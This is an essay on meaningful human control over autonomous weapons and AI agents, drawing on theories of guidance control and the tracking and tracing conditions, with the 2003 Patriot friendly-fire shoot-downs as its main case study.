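# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and AI agents: responsiveness to reasons and the attribution of action

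## What human control is meant to secure, and the theory of guidance control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over a system's use to be properly responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars and other machines that act without a person directing each step, and they disagree about what it requires.

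An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some have existed for decades, such as warship guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles, and shells that use sensors to find a target after firing. An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and taking many steps with little step-by-step direction. Someone might tell one to arrange a trip, and it would compare flights, fill in the forms and pay. When something goes wrong, both raise the questions of whether anyone controlled what happened and whose act it was.

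Soldiers and engineers often describe control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until she does something, as when a drone fires only on its pilot's command. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. She is out of the loop if it acts and nobody can step in. These terms don't specify what she knows, how long she has to act, or whether anything she could do would make a difference.

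### The campaign for meaningful control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to the UK government, which had just told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence had been less strict in a 2011 doctrine note, which described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war.

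The two positions are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 pointed out that every weapon anyone envisages would have a human setting some parameters of its mission. If that were enough, the government's promise would rule nothing out. The worry was fair, because in the Commons debate of June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated the promise and added that, where defensive systems run automatically, a person is always involved in setting the parameters.

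Article 36 asked for more, and listed three requirements as a minimum:

- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack need to know about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, what the mission is for, and what effects the weapon will have there, at once and later.
- Action: a human operator must do something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

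All of this was meant to apply to each individual attack. One attack may cover several objects, but in Article 36's view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon proceeds to further attacks that each need a separate, timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects.

The group also argued from the nature of law. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula gives the tipping point, so somebody has to make a moral judgement. The rules also draw their authority from people who could break them and repeatedly choose not to. The group thought it unlikely that anyone would want to field machines that were free to violate the law. On this argument, human freedom is part of what control is meant to protect.

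Article 36 (2015) told British MPs that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs her to. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the whole requirement for meaningful human control from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a human who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, without clarity or awareness, does not control anything in a substantive sense. They acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mainly signaled that the concept still needed a definition. They sketched four elements of such control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action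 and the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to some standard.

The openness helped the phrase to spread and let people build it into their definitions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. On that definition, it makes no sense to ask whether such a weapon could be under meaningful control. The question stays open if an autonomous weapon is simply one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, and it is the more useful question to ask. The UK government came to accept that talks planned for 2017 should begin with working definitions, including one of "human control", a change that Article 36 welcomed in its notice *UK government*.

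In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They explain why a human's presence is not enough. A person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or she may lack the information or the options to do anything useful, as when her whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on (an example they take from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre). Even a person who contributes through intentional action may lack meaningful control if she cannot respond appropriately under the pressure of the moment or does not understand what the system can do.

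Some liability, such as strict liability for damage, requires only a causal link, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that simply names an officer to answer for a machine's conduct may therefore be treating the officer unfairly, and the courts may not convict. The alternative is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to be responsible but no one can fairly be held responsible.

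By 2018 there were rival proposals for avoiding this. Mark Roorda thought that NATO's existing targeting procedures, properly followed, preserve enough control. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator decide to start each attack, close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that nobody can judge between such proposals without an account of what control is, and they looked for one in the philosophy of moral responsibility.

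### Responsibility and the free will dispute

A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it, and to respond with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes. Philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires both control and knowledge. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the vial controls her hand but does not know what she is injecting. A man shoved into a passer-by may see what is about to happen but has no control over it.

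Most of the argument has been about control. Causal determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, settle everything that happens later. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this. The libertarians among them believe that people have free will and that not all their acts are fully caused by earlier events, while free will sceptics believe that nobody has this freedom and that nobody is ever morally responsible.

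Some libertarians explain this freedom by agent causation, the view that the agent herself causes her decision and that her causing it cannot be reduced to causation by events within her, such as the formation of an intention. Thomas Reid defended a view of this kind in the eighteenth century. On this view, control is a power of the person rather than a feature of the process through which she acts.

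Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought a person acted freely if her act came from her own desires and character and nobody forced her. This counts too many acts as free, because people with severe mental disorders also act from their own desires. Present-day compatibilists instead require a capacity for rational control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven follow this last group. If responsibility rested on a special power that only humans have, they argue, then handing any decision to a machine might be enough to remove human responsibility. If it rests on a capacity for rational control, one can ask how much of that capacity remains when a machine stands between the person and the result. They take no side in the general debate about free will, and they think the theory they borrow could be a promising starting point for systems even if it is wrong about people. This approach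 is reasonable, but an objection to the theory as an account of human responsibility may also apply to its new use.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory of guidance control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It distinguishes two kinds of control, which Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls regulative and guidance control. An agent has regulative control if she really could have chosen and done something else. She has guidance control if she guides what she actually does in a certain way, whether or not she had alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

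They support this with a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A benevolent demon, Jerry Garcia, also wants him to play and has secretly arranged to manipulate him if he shows any sign that he will not. Zappa shows no such sign, so the demon does nothing. Zappa could not have done anything except play, but he plays for his own reasons, and it is hard to see why a demon who never intervenes should make him less responsible for playing.

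An opponent can say that Zappa did have an alternative, since he could have shown the sign. Fischer replies by supposing that an agent is not responsible because he has no alternatives. It seems incredible that this agent would become responsible merely because he might involuntarily blush or furrow his brow and so trigger an intervention. Fischer admits that such considerations are not decisive, and he doubts that anyone in this dispute has a decisive argument.

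The example is also a problem for Fischer. Suppose that Jimi Hendrix asks Zappa to play the guitar. Ordinarily Zappa would put the banjo down, which suggests that he responds to reasons. With the demon standing by, he would go on playing the banjo whatever Hendrix asked, so as a whole person in his situation he is unresponsive. Fischer and Ravizza therefore shift attention from the agent to what they call the mechanism, the process that actually leads to the action. To test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, one keeps it the same, removes the demon, changes the reasons and asks what would happen. These imagined scenarios may not be open to Zappa, but they show a disposition that the mechanism has anyway, just as a vase locked in a cabinet is still fragile.

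*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) summarizes the theory as holding that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism.

Responding to reasons involves recognising them, which Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, and turning them into choice and conduct, which they call reactivity. Strong responsiveness requires that, whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent acting from the same mechanism would recognise that reason and act on it. This asks too much, because anyone who knowingly does wrong has failed to act on a sufficient reason, so no one could be blamed for knowing wrongdoing. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent, acting from the same mechanism, does otherwise for a sufficient reason. Some very odd people would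 meet this requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of recent compatibilist theories, gives the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum.

Moderate responsiveness lies between the two and requires much more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism must be regularly receptive, which means there is a range of possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios must form an understandable pattern, so someone who sees that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket should also see that $6 million is too much. Some of the reasons must be moral. The reactivity condition requires only one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to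 do otherwise and therefore does otherwise. So if Matilda hears that her mother has had an accident, says that she really ought to go, and keeps dancing, she can still be responsible for staying, provided that she would leave for a sane range of other reasons.

The remaining part is ownership. A hypnotist or a brain surgeon might install a perfectly responsive mechanism in someone, and its products would hardly be hers. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism, which normally happens gradually as a child grows up and receives a moral education. It has three parts:

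- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices have effects in the world.
- She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes because of how she acts.
- These beliefs about herself rest, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

Ownership can extend to a procedure that is not itself rational. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who consciously decides an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the coin is random and that others will hold her to account, so she cannot blame the coin.

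Alfred Mele describes Phil, an otherwise normal adult whom a philosopher has persuaded that nobody is a fit target of the reactive attitudes. Phil fails the second part of ownership, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory he is not responsible for anything he does, which seems to excuse him too easily. In reply, Fischer was prepared to drop that part. His concession has some bearing on machines, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their requirement about people on ownership, including the awareness that others may rightly hold one to account. Other critics doubt that the third part rules out manipulation, since a skilful manipulator might implant the beliefs together with what looks like good evidence for them. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer replies that direct and immediate manipulation defeats ownership, but that a designer who fixes someone's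 course at the beginning of life and then leaves him alone does not defeat it. Incompatibilists see no principled difference between the two cases.

### The agoraphobic at the window

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a case like this to illustrate a failure of guidance control. A man with severe agoraphobia sees from his window that someone has collapsed in the street. He could help without serious risk, but he stays indoors.

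The man is receptive. He sees that the stranger's need is a reason to go out, and he would also recognise a crying child or a friend's call for help as reasons, so the pattern is sane and includes moral reasons. His reactivity is the problem, because the phobia keeps him inside despite reasons he accepts. Ownership depends on how he sees himself. If he believes, with good grounds, that it is up to him whether he goes out and that his neighbours may fairly resent his staying in, he has taken responsibility for the mechanism. If he knows from long experience that fear will keep him inside whatever he decides, he no longer sees his choice as effective, and he fails the first part of taking responsibility. Fischer says the same of an addict who knows that he cannot resist the drug. If the man could have telephoned for an ambulance and did not bother, he may well be to blame for that omission,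 because it came from another mechanism.

Described this way, the theory gives the answer most people would give, but its actual wording may not. Mele's agoraphobe, Fred, has not left his house in ten years, but he would leave if there were a raging fire. Weak reactivity requires only one such scenario in which he reacts to a sufficient reason, and Fischer accepts that Fred therefore counts as responsible for staying in.

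### Does reacting to one reason show a capacity to react to others?

Fischer and Ravizza defend the low bar by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. Their theory needs this claim. Suppose that determinism is true and a woman knowingly does wrong. She did not react to the moral reason against it, and the critics Michael McKenna and Paul Russell note that nothing in her actual situation suggests that she would have. The evidence for her capacity is that she would have reacted to other reasons, but people blame her for failing to react to this one. The theory can justify that blame only if being able to react to other reasons means she could also have reacted to the moral one.

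Fred makes the claim hard to believe. A man who will go out only to escape a fire seems able to react only to fires. Fischer replies that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular setting, so Fred's difficulty does not prove an incapacity. He would also accept a stricter test with "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions to remote or extreme reasons would not show enough responsiveness for responsibility, though he concedes that the borders of the spheres would be hard to draw. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further, arguing that responsibility takes a much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require. Accepting the stricter test seems the better reply, since it makes the theory less neat but leaves its compatibilist part intact.

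Todd and Tognazzini found a matching weakness in the theory's receptivity condition. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. If this pattern of recognition is understandable, he is responsible under the theory for slapping you, though he could not have seen the reason against it. If it is not, he escapes responsibility even for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

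They consider three repairs. The first holds that receptivity too is all of a piece, which implausibly denies that anyone could have a local blind spot. The second holds that it is all of a piece within a type of reason, which is more plausible but fails for a Tony who is blind to pain as such and has no other reason to refrain. They settle on the third, which requires some possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. One might treat reactivity in the same way and ask whether there is any scenario in which Fred, acting from the same mechanism, goes out because a stranger has collapsed. The answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism, for example whether it would still be the same if his fear were much milder.

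### What counts as the same mechanism?

Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling mechanisms apart, and rely on examples. In one, Brown is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would resist it only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. They conclude that a different mechanism would then be at work, so his resisting would not be evidence about the mechanism he ordinarily acts from. McKenna asks what entitles them to conclude this, rather than that Brown has one mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. They have a stake in the answer, since such a mechanism would be a counterexample to their claim about reactivity. The case of Fred strengthens the objection. A raging fire presumably gives an agoraphobe much more energy and focus, yet Fischer treats Fred's flight as evidence about the mechanism that keeps him at home.

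Ishtiyaque Haji's remedy is to hold fixed the desire that leads to the action, identified by the motives that give it its strength together with the agent's scheme of values. Defined this way, a severe addict's desire for the drug would yield only to a few reasons, such as fear of immediate death, and Haji counts that as too little responsiveness. The Stanford survey sees no reason why Fischer and Ravizza could not accept this as a friendly amendment. But Haji's remedy gets the right result by judging how wide a range of reasons the mechanism reacts to, which amounts to giving up the one-scenario test. Carolina Sartorio proposes to do without mechanisms. On her view, the absence of a reason can be among the actual causes of an act, so Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix did not come in and ask for the guitar.

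The question becomes harder when the theory is extended to machines, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need it to be. They treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which a person acts. Responsiveness becomes the condition that the system's behaviour tracks human reasons and the relevant facts, and ownership becomes the condition that its outcomes trace back to a person who understands the system. In Fred's case, the dispute is about where one process in a single mind ends and another begins. For a weapon, somebody has to decide whether the mechanism includes the sensors, the software, the operator's training and the orders she received, and whether it is still the same mechanism after a software update.

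## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003: the tracking and tracing conditions

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the system misclassified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile, and both times people decided to fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in a footnote that Patriot is arguably not fully autonomous, because a person has to act before it attacks. The two incidents are therefore a useful test of their theory, since both attacks would count as controlled if having a person in the loop were enough for control.

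### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of the aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

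The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted challenges but lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

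The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable, because its members had witness statements from British and American personnel, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing how quickly crews must decide about ballistic missiles. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

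The F/A-18 was shot down eleven days later near Karbala, in central Iraq, while returning to its aircraft carrier. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery misidentified it as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it and the unit it was defending. Each report made everyone more confident that they had detected the same hostile missile. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's public summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

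Nobody was punished. In the Tornado case, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. It is less clear whether the crew that shot down the F/A-18 did the same. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of a news story, reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but it gives no details, and the Washington Post's article on the same summary mentions no violations.

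Other reviewers looked beyond the crews. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited a heavy missile attack, not these conditions. Hawley's team found that prewar tests had shown the software misclassifying targets, but the developers had not fully dealt with the problem and the operators' training did not cover it. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that blames twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

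### The weapon as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control concerns processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to machines by drawing on the view that human thinking happens partly outside the head. The best-known defence of this view is *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their main example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes addresses in a notebook he always carries, and the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

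If a notebook can be part of how someone remembers, a weapon system can be part of how someone decides. The decision-making mechanism then includes the weapon, its displays and the people who use it. Meaningful human control requires that this mechanism respond to reasons (tracking) and belong to the agent (tracing), two conditions that can also be applied to a mind.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe what follows if the weapon is treated as part of a human mechanism, but they do not argue at length that it is one. This hardly matters for responsiveness. Someone who believes that the mind does not extend beyond the head can still agree that people act through tools, and that a person whose tools do not respond to her reasons has lost some control over what she does. It matters a good deal for ownership, because the theory requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, and people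 do not grow up with a missile battery as they do with their own faculties.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, and Nozick wanted to explain why some justified true beliefs are not knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an example about tennis. You are watching Federer serve for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you go to the kitchen. It starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him serving at match point, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. When the rain stops, he does win. Your belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because you based it on a recording of last year's match.

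On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

You fail the third condition, because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. The "were" and "would" matter because in elementary logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So once P is true, "if P is not true, S does not believe it" is true whatever S believes. Nozick instead uses subjunctive conditionals, which are about what would happen if things were different. Logicians often write them with □→. With B for "S believes that P" and ¬ for "not", the last two conditions become ¬P □→ ¬B and P □→ B.

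Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same pattern to a soldier who uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target. If she used it to check, it would indicate children when they were present and would not when they were absent. A probabilistic system can qualify, but someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand.

The system must track the moral reasons of the relevant people as well as the facts, so that if their reasons were different in a way that mattered, its behaviour would change accordingly. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the law might allow the soldier to attack, her reasons change and the system should adjust. The authors add that this responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many devices and layers of software stand between a person and the result. They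 compare a system that fails this condition to someone acting under a phobia or a powerful drug, whose behaviour has mental causes but is not under rational control.

### Accurate, but tracking the wrong thing

A system can do well in tests and still fail the tracking condition. For example, an image classifier that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues described in 2016 told wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the background was enough to give the right answer.

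Suppose a test set has 500 photographs of wolves and 500 of huskies, with snow behind 490 of the wolves and 10 of the huskies. A classifier that calls everything in snow a wolf, and everything else a husky, gets 980 right. A second classifier looks at the animal and errs on 5 percent of photographs whatever the background. Suppose both then classify another 1,000 photographs, taken in winter, with snow behind every animal.

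| Invented example | Right on the test photographs | Right on the winter photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that detects snow | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Classifier that looks at the animal | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |

Anyone choosing by test results would pick the snow detector. But it would classify a husky in snow as a wolf, so it does not track the difference between the two animals. The other classifier makes more mistakes on the test but tracks the difference fairly well.

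Patriot's criteria had a similar but milder fault. They picked out objects that flew like an anti-radiation missile and did not answer an identification challenge. If the object approaching the battery in Kuwait had been such a missile, the system would very probably have classified it as one. But the criteria did not meet the other condition, that the system would not classify the object as a missile if it were not one. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss a missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one.

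According to the Defense Science Board, the encrypted IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises, so a silent transponder was not a remote possibility. Patriot therefore cannot be defended on the grounds that a working transponder would have prevented the error and that the system distinguished friendly aircraft from missiles in nearly all the situations it met. Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is a low rate of error, about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts only eleven engagements by US Patriot units, of which two (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. A threshold of reliability needs to specify which of these rates it applies to.

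### Whose reasons did Patriot respond to?

The crew in Kuwait had reason to protect themselves and the ground troops from missiles, and reason not to kill friendly airmen. Patriot responded well to the first reason, but when an aircraft's transponder was silent, the system did not respond to the second. The crew could not make up for this because they had no independent picture of the sky and had learned not to doubt the display. The mechanism included a doctrine of engaging early as well as a computer. Waiting might have helped, but the doctrine prevented the computer from correcting itself.

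The failure is clearer for the commanders. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned air defence role. The commanders did not want it to attack aircraft, yet it shot down two.

Patriot came closest to responding to the reasons of its designers, who wanted it to recognise any anti-radiation missile an enemy might have. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators rather than those of the operator. If the designers' reasons were the relevant ones, one might argue that Patriot met the tracking condition on the night it destroyed the Tornado. They avoid this result by requiring the system to track the reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and they admit that deciding which reasons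 are relevant is a moral judgement. Two people can therefore accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a weapon meets it, because they disagree about what the weapon ought to respond to. In Kuwait it would be hard to defend leaving the lives of coalition pilots out of the relevant reasons, but other cases will be less easy.

Tracking can be improved by changing a system's surroundings as well as its software. One proposal is to build separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, so that the cars never meet any. The Defense Science Board applied the same idea when it recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. The Tornado had flown the published route home, but the people who wrote the procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

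### Tracing

Theorists of responsibility use "tracing" to explain, for example, why a drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though he may have been too drunk to control the car. His responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. If someone else had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have to extend the idea to many people and to machines. Their example is aircraft collision avoidance systems, which pilots normally obey in split-second emergencies but may override. Before a pilot relies on such a system, he should check whether it will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check for him. If he could have checked but did not, and then cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission. But he cannot check everything, so he has to rely on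 engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If they failed in their work and he did nothing wrong, the responsibility may trace to them. Designers should not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system meets both of these requirements:

- Technical understanding: she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
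- Moral understanding: she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly react to her with blame or other moral attitudes because of how the system affects the world and the role she has.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and to accept responsibility for its use. Someone who knows the limits but thinks they are somebody else's concern has no motive to act on that knowledge, and someone who feels responsible but overestimates the weapon doesn't know that there is anything to do. On this view, tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards, and prevention takes a person who is both able and motivated to step in.

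### Who understood Patriot?

The crews had moral understanding, since soldiers who fire a missile know that others will hold them to account for where it goes. They lacked technical understanding, because nobody had told them how often the software was wrong and they could hardly have found out in a command vehicle during a war. The reluctance to blame them is consistent with this lack of technical understanding. Lieutenant White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the young men responsible, although the reason he gave was the pressure of combat.

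The commanders also had moral understanding, since answering for what their units do is part of their role. Their technical understanding is more doubtful. Mark Roorda proposes that NATO's targeting procedures preserve enough control, but this depends on commanders knowing when a weapon will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without being near the attack in space or time, but they doubt that procedures can guarantee this knowledge. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy and explosive power, the chance that civilians are present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and how well trained the operators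 are. A procedure can require a general to assess all this without giving her the ability to do it.

The commanders of 2003 had some of the relevant information, since exercises had shown that IFF was unreliable. Hawley is less certain about the misclassifications, writing that users did not learn about these problems or, if they did, took little effective action.

The developers and testers were the most likely to understand the system technically. They knew that the software misclassified targets. Hawley reports that they assumed operators would compensate, and that no test checked this assumption. People involved in development commonly dismissed human performance problems as training issues for somebody else to fix later, and most of these problems were never fixed.

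This is very close to a hypothetical case in the 2018 paper. In it, the programmers are well aware of a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make those decisions properly. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon, for lack of training or experience. Nobody intends any misuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no individual satisfies the tracing condition. The case also shows why it would not be enough for the two kinds of understanding to be split between designers and commanders. Communication would close the gap, because a commander who learns the weapon's limits from the designers then has both kinds herself.

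Whether Patriot met the tracing condition depends on how one reads a few words in it. A person satisfies the condition if she understands or "is in the position to understand". On a generous reading, Patriot would pass, because a senior official could have asked for the test reports and a developer could have reflected that the victims' families might blame him. On a strict reading, someone must actually have understood, and the public reports identify no such person. The paper is inconsistent on this point. It uses the generous wording in its definition but later says that a weapon may be out of control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own.

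The strict reading would let a commander take a weapon out of meaningful human control by refusing to see himself as answerable for it, much as Mele's Phil seems to escape responsibility by adopting a philosophical theory. The generous reading prevents this, but it counts people who could have known and never asked, and such people do not prevent accidents. It is better to apply different standards to blame and control. For blame afterwards, it may be enough that someone could and should have understood, but control at the time requires someone who actually understands.

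### A deliberate unlawful attack

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war can still be under meaningful human control. They hold that this is so when a commander knows the weapon cannot comply, uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, and gets that advantage.

Tracing is easy to establish for a commander who knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians, because she knows what it will do and that others may condemn her for it. Tracking is harder to establish, since the weapon does not respond to the presence of civilians or to any other reason the law recognises. One reply is that it does respond to the commander's own bad reasons and to the features of the environment that matter to her plan. Control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. This seems right as a claim about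 responsibility, since it would be strange if a commander could escape blame for a war crime by choosing a weapon too crude to be used lawfully. Under the theory of guidance control, people are likewise responsible for knowing wrongdoing.

The explanation fits less well with the rest of the paper. Elsewhere the paper agrees with critics that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. So the same weapon, doing the same thing in the same village, would be out of control if a well-meaning commander launched it by mistake and under control if a cynical one launched it on purpose. This is not contradictory, since tracking is a relation between a system and somebody's reasons, but it means that "relevant" refers to the reasons the law recognises in the first case and to the commander's own reasons in the second.

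The idea of the extended mechanism offers a better explanation, because the mechanism includes the cynical commander. She can recognise the reasons against the attack, as wrongdoers usually can, and she could have acted on them by not launching. Her own responsiveness makes her blameworthy, so the weapon needn't be responsive too. On this explanation, the weapon's crude behaviour counts in favour of control only because she foresaw it, not because it matched her aims. The explanation covers the decision to launch, but philosophers disagree about whether a commander still controls a weapon if she changes her mind while it is on its way.

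### Can a shared mechanism be anyone's own?

People normally come to own the way they make decisions as they grow up, but nobody has that kind of history with a Patriot battery. Software engineers, trainers, the people who wrote the rules of engagement and successive crews all contributed to how it worked, and most of them never met.

The coin toss provides the most promising answer, because the person who tosses the coin owns the result by knowingly relying on it. Likewise, a commander who knows how a weapon behaves can adopt it, faults included, without having built any of it. Several people could adopt the same weapon, just as two people can both be responsible for a decision they make together. So a shared mechanism can be someone's own, provided she knows what she is relying on. The Patriot crews did not meet this condition, because they relied on the software as one relies on a thermometer,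 without knowing that it could mistake one kind of object for another.

Clark and Chalmers's theory of extended minds counts the notebook as part of the man's mind partly because he trusts it automatically, as other people trust their memories. The Patriot crews trusted their display in much the same way, and the reviewers criticised that trust. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". A weapon could therefore become more fully part of its operators' thinking while they lost control of it. This is a reason to base the extension on tools that people knowingly adopt rather than on the theory of extended minds.

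The F/A-18 shoot-down raises a further difficulty, because no single person's reliance explains the error. Two batteries and a command centre each had some reason to believe the others, and none had reason to suspect that all three were misreading the same aircraft, so their reports seemed to confirm one another. The group as a whole failed to track the facts, although each member responded fairly sensibly to what the others said. The group can be called a mechanism, but it is not clear which person or body that mechanism belongs to.

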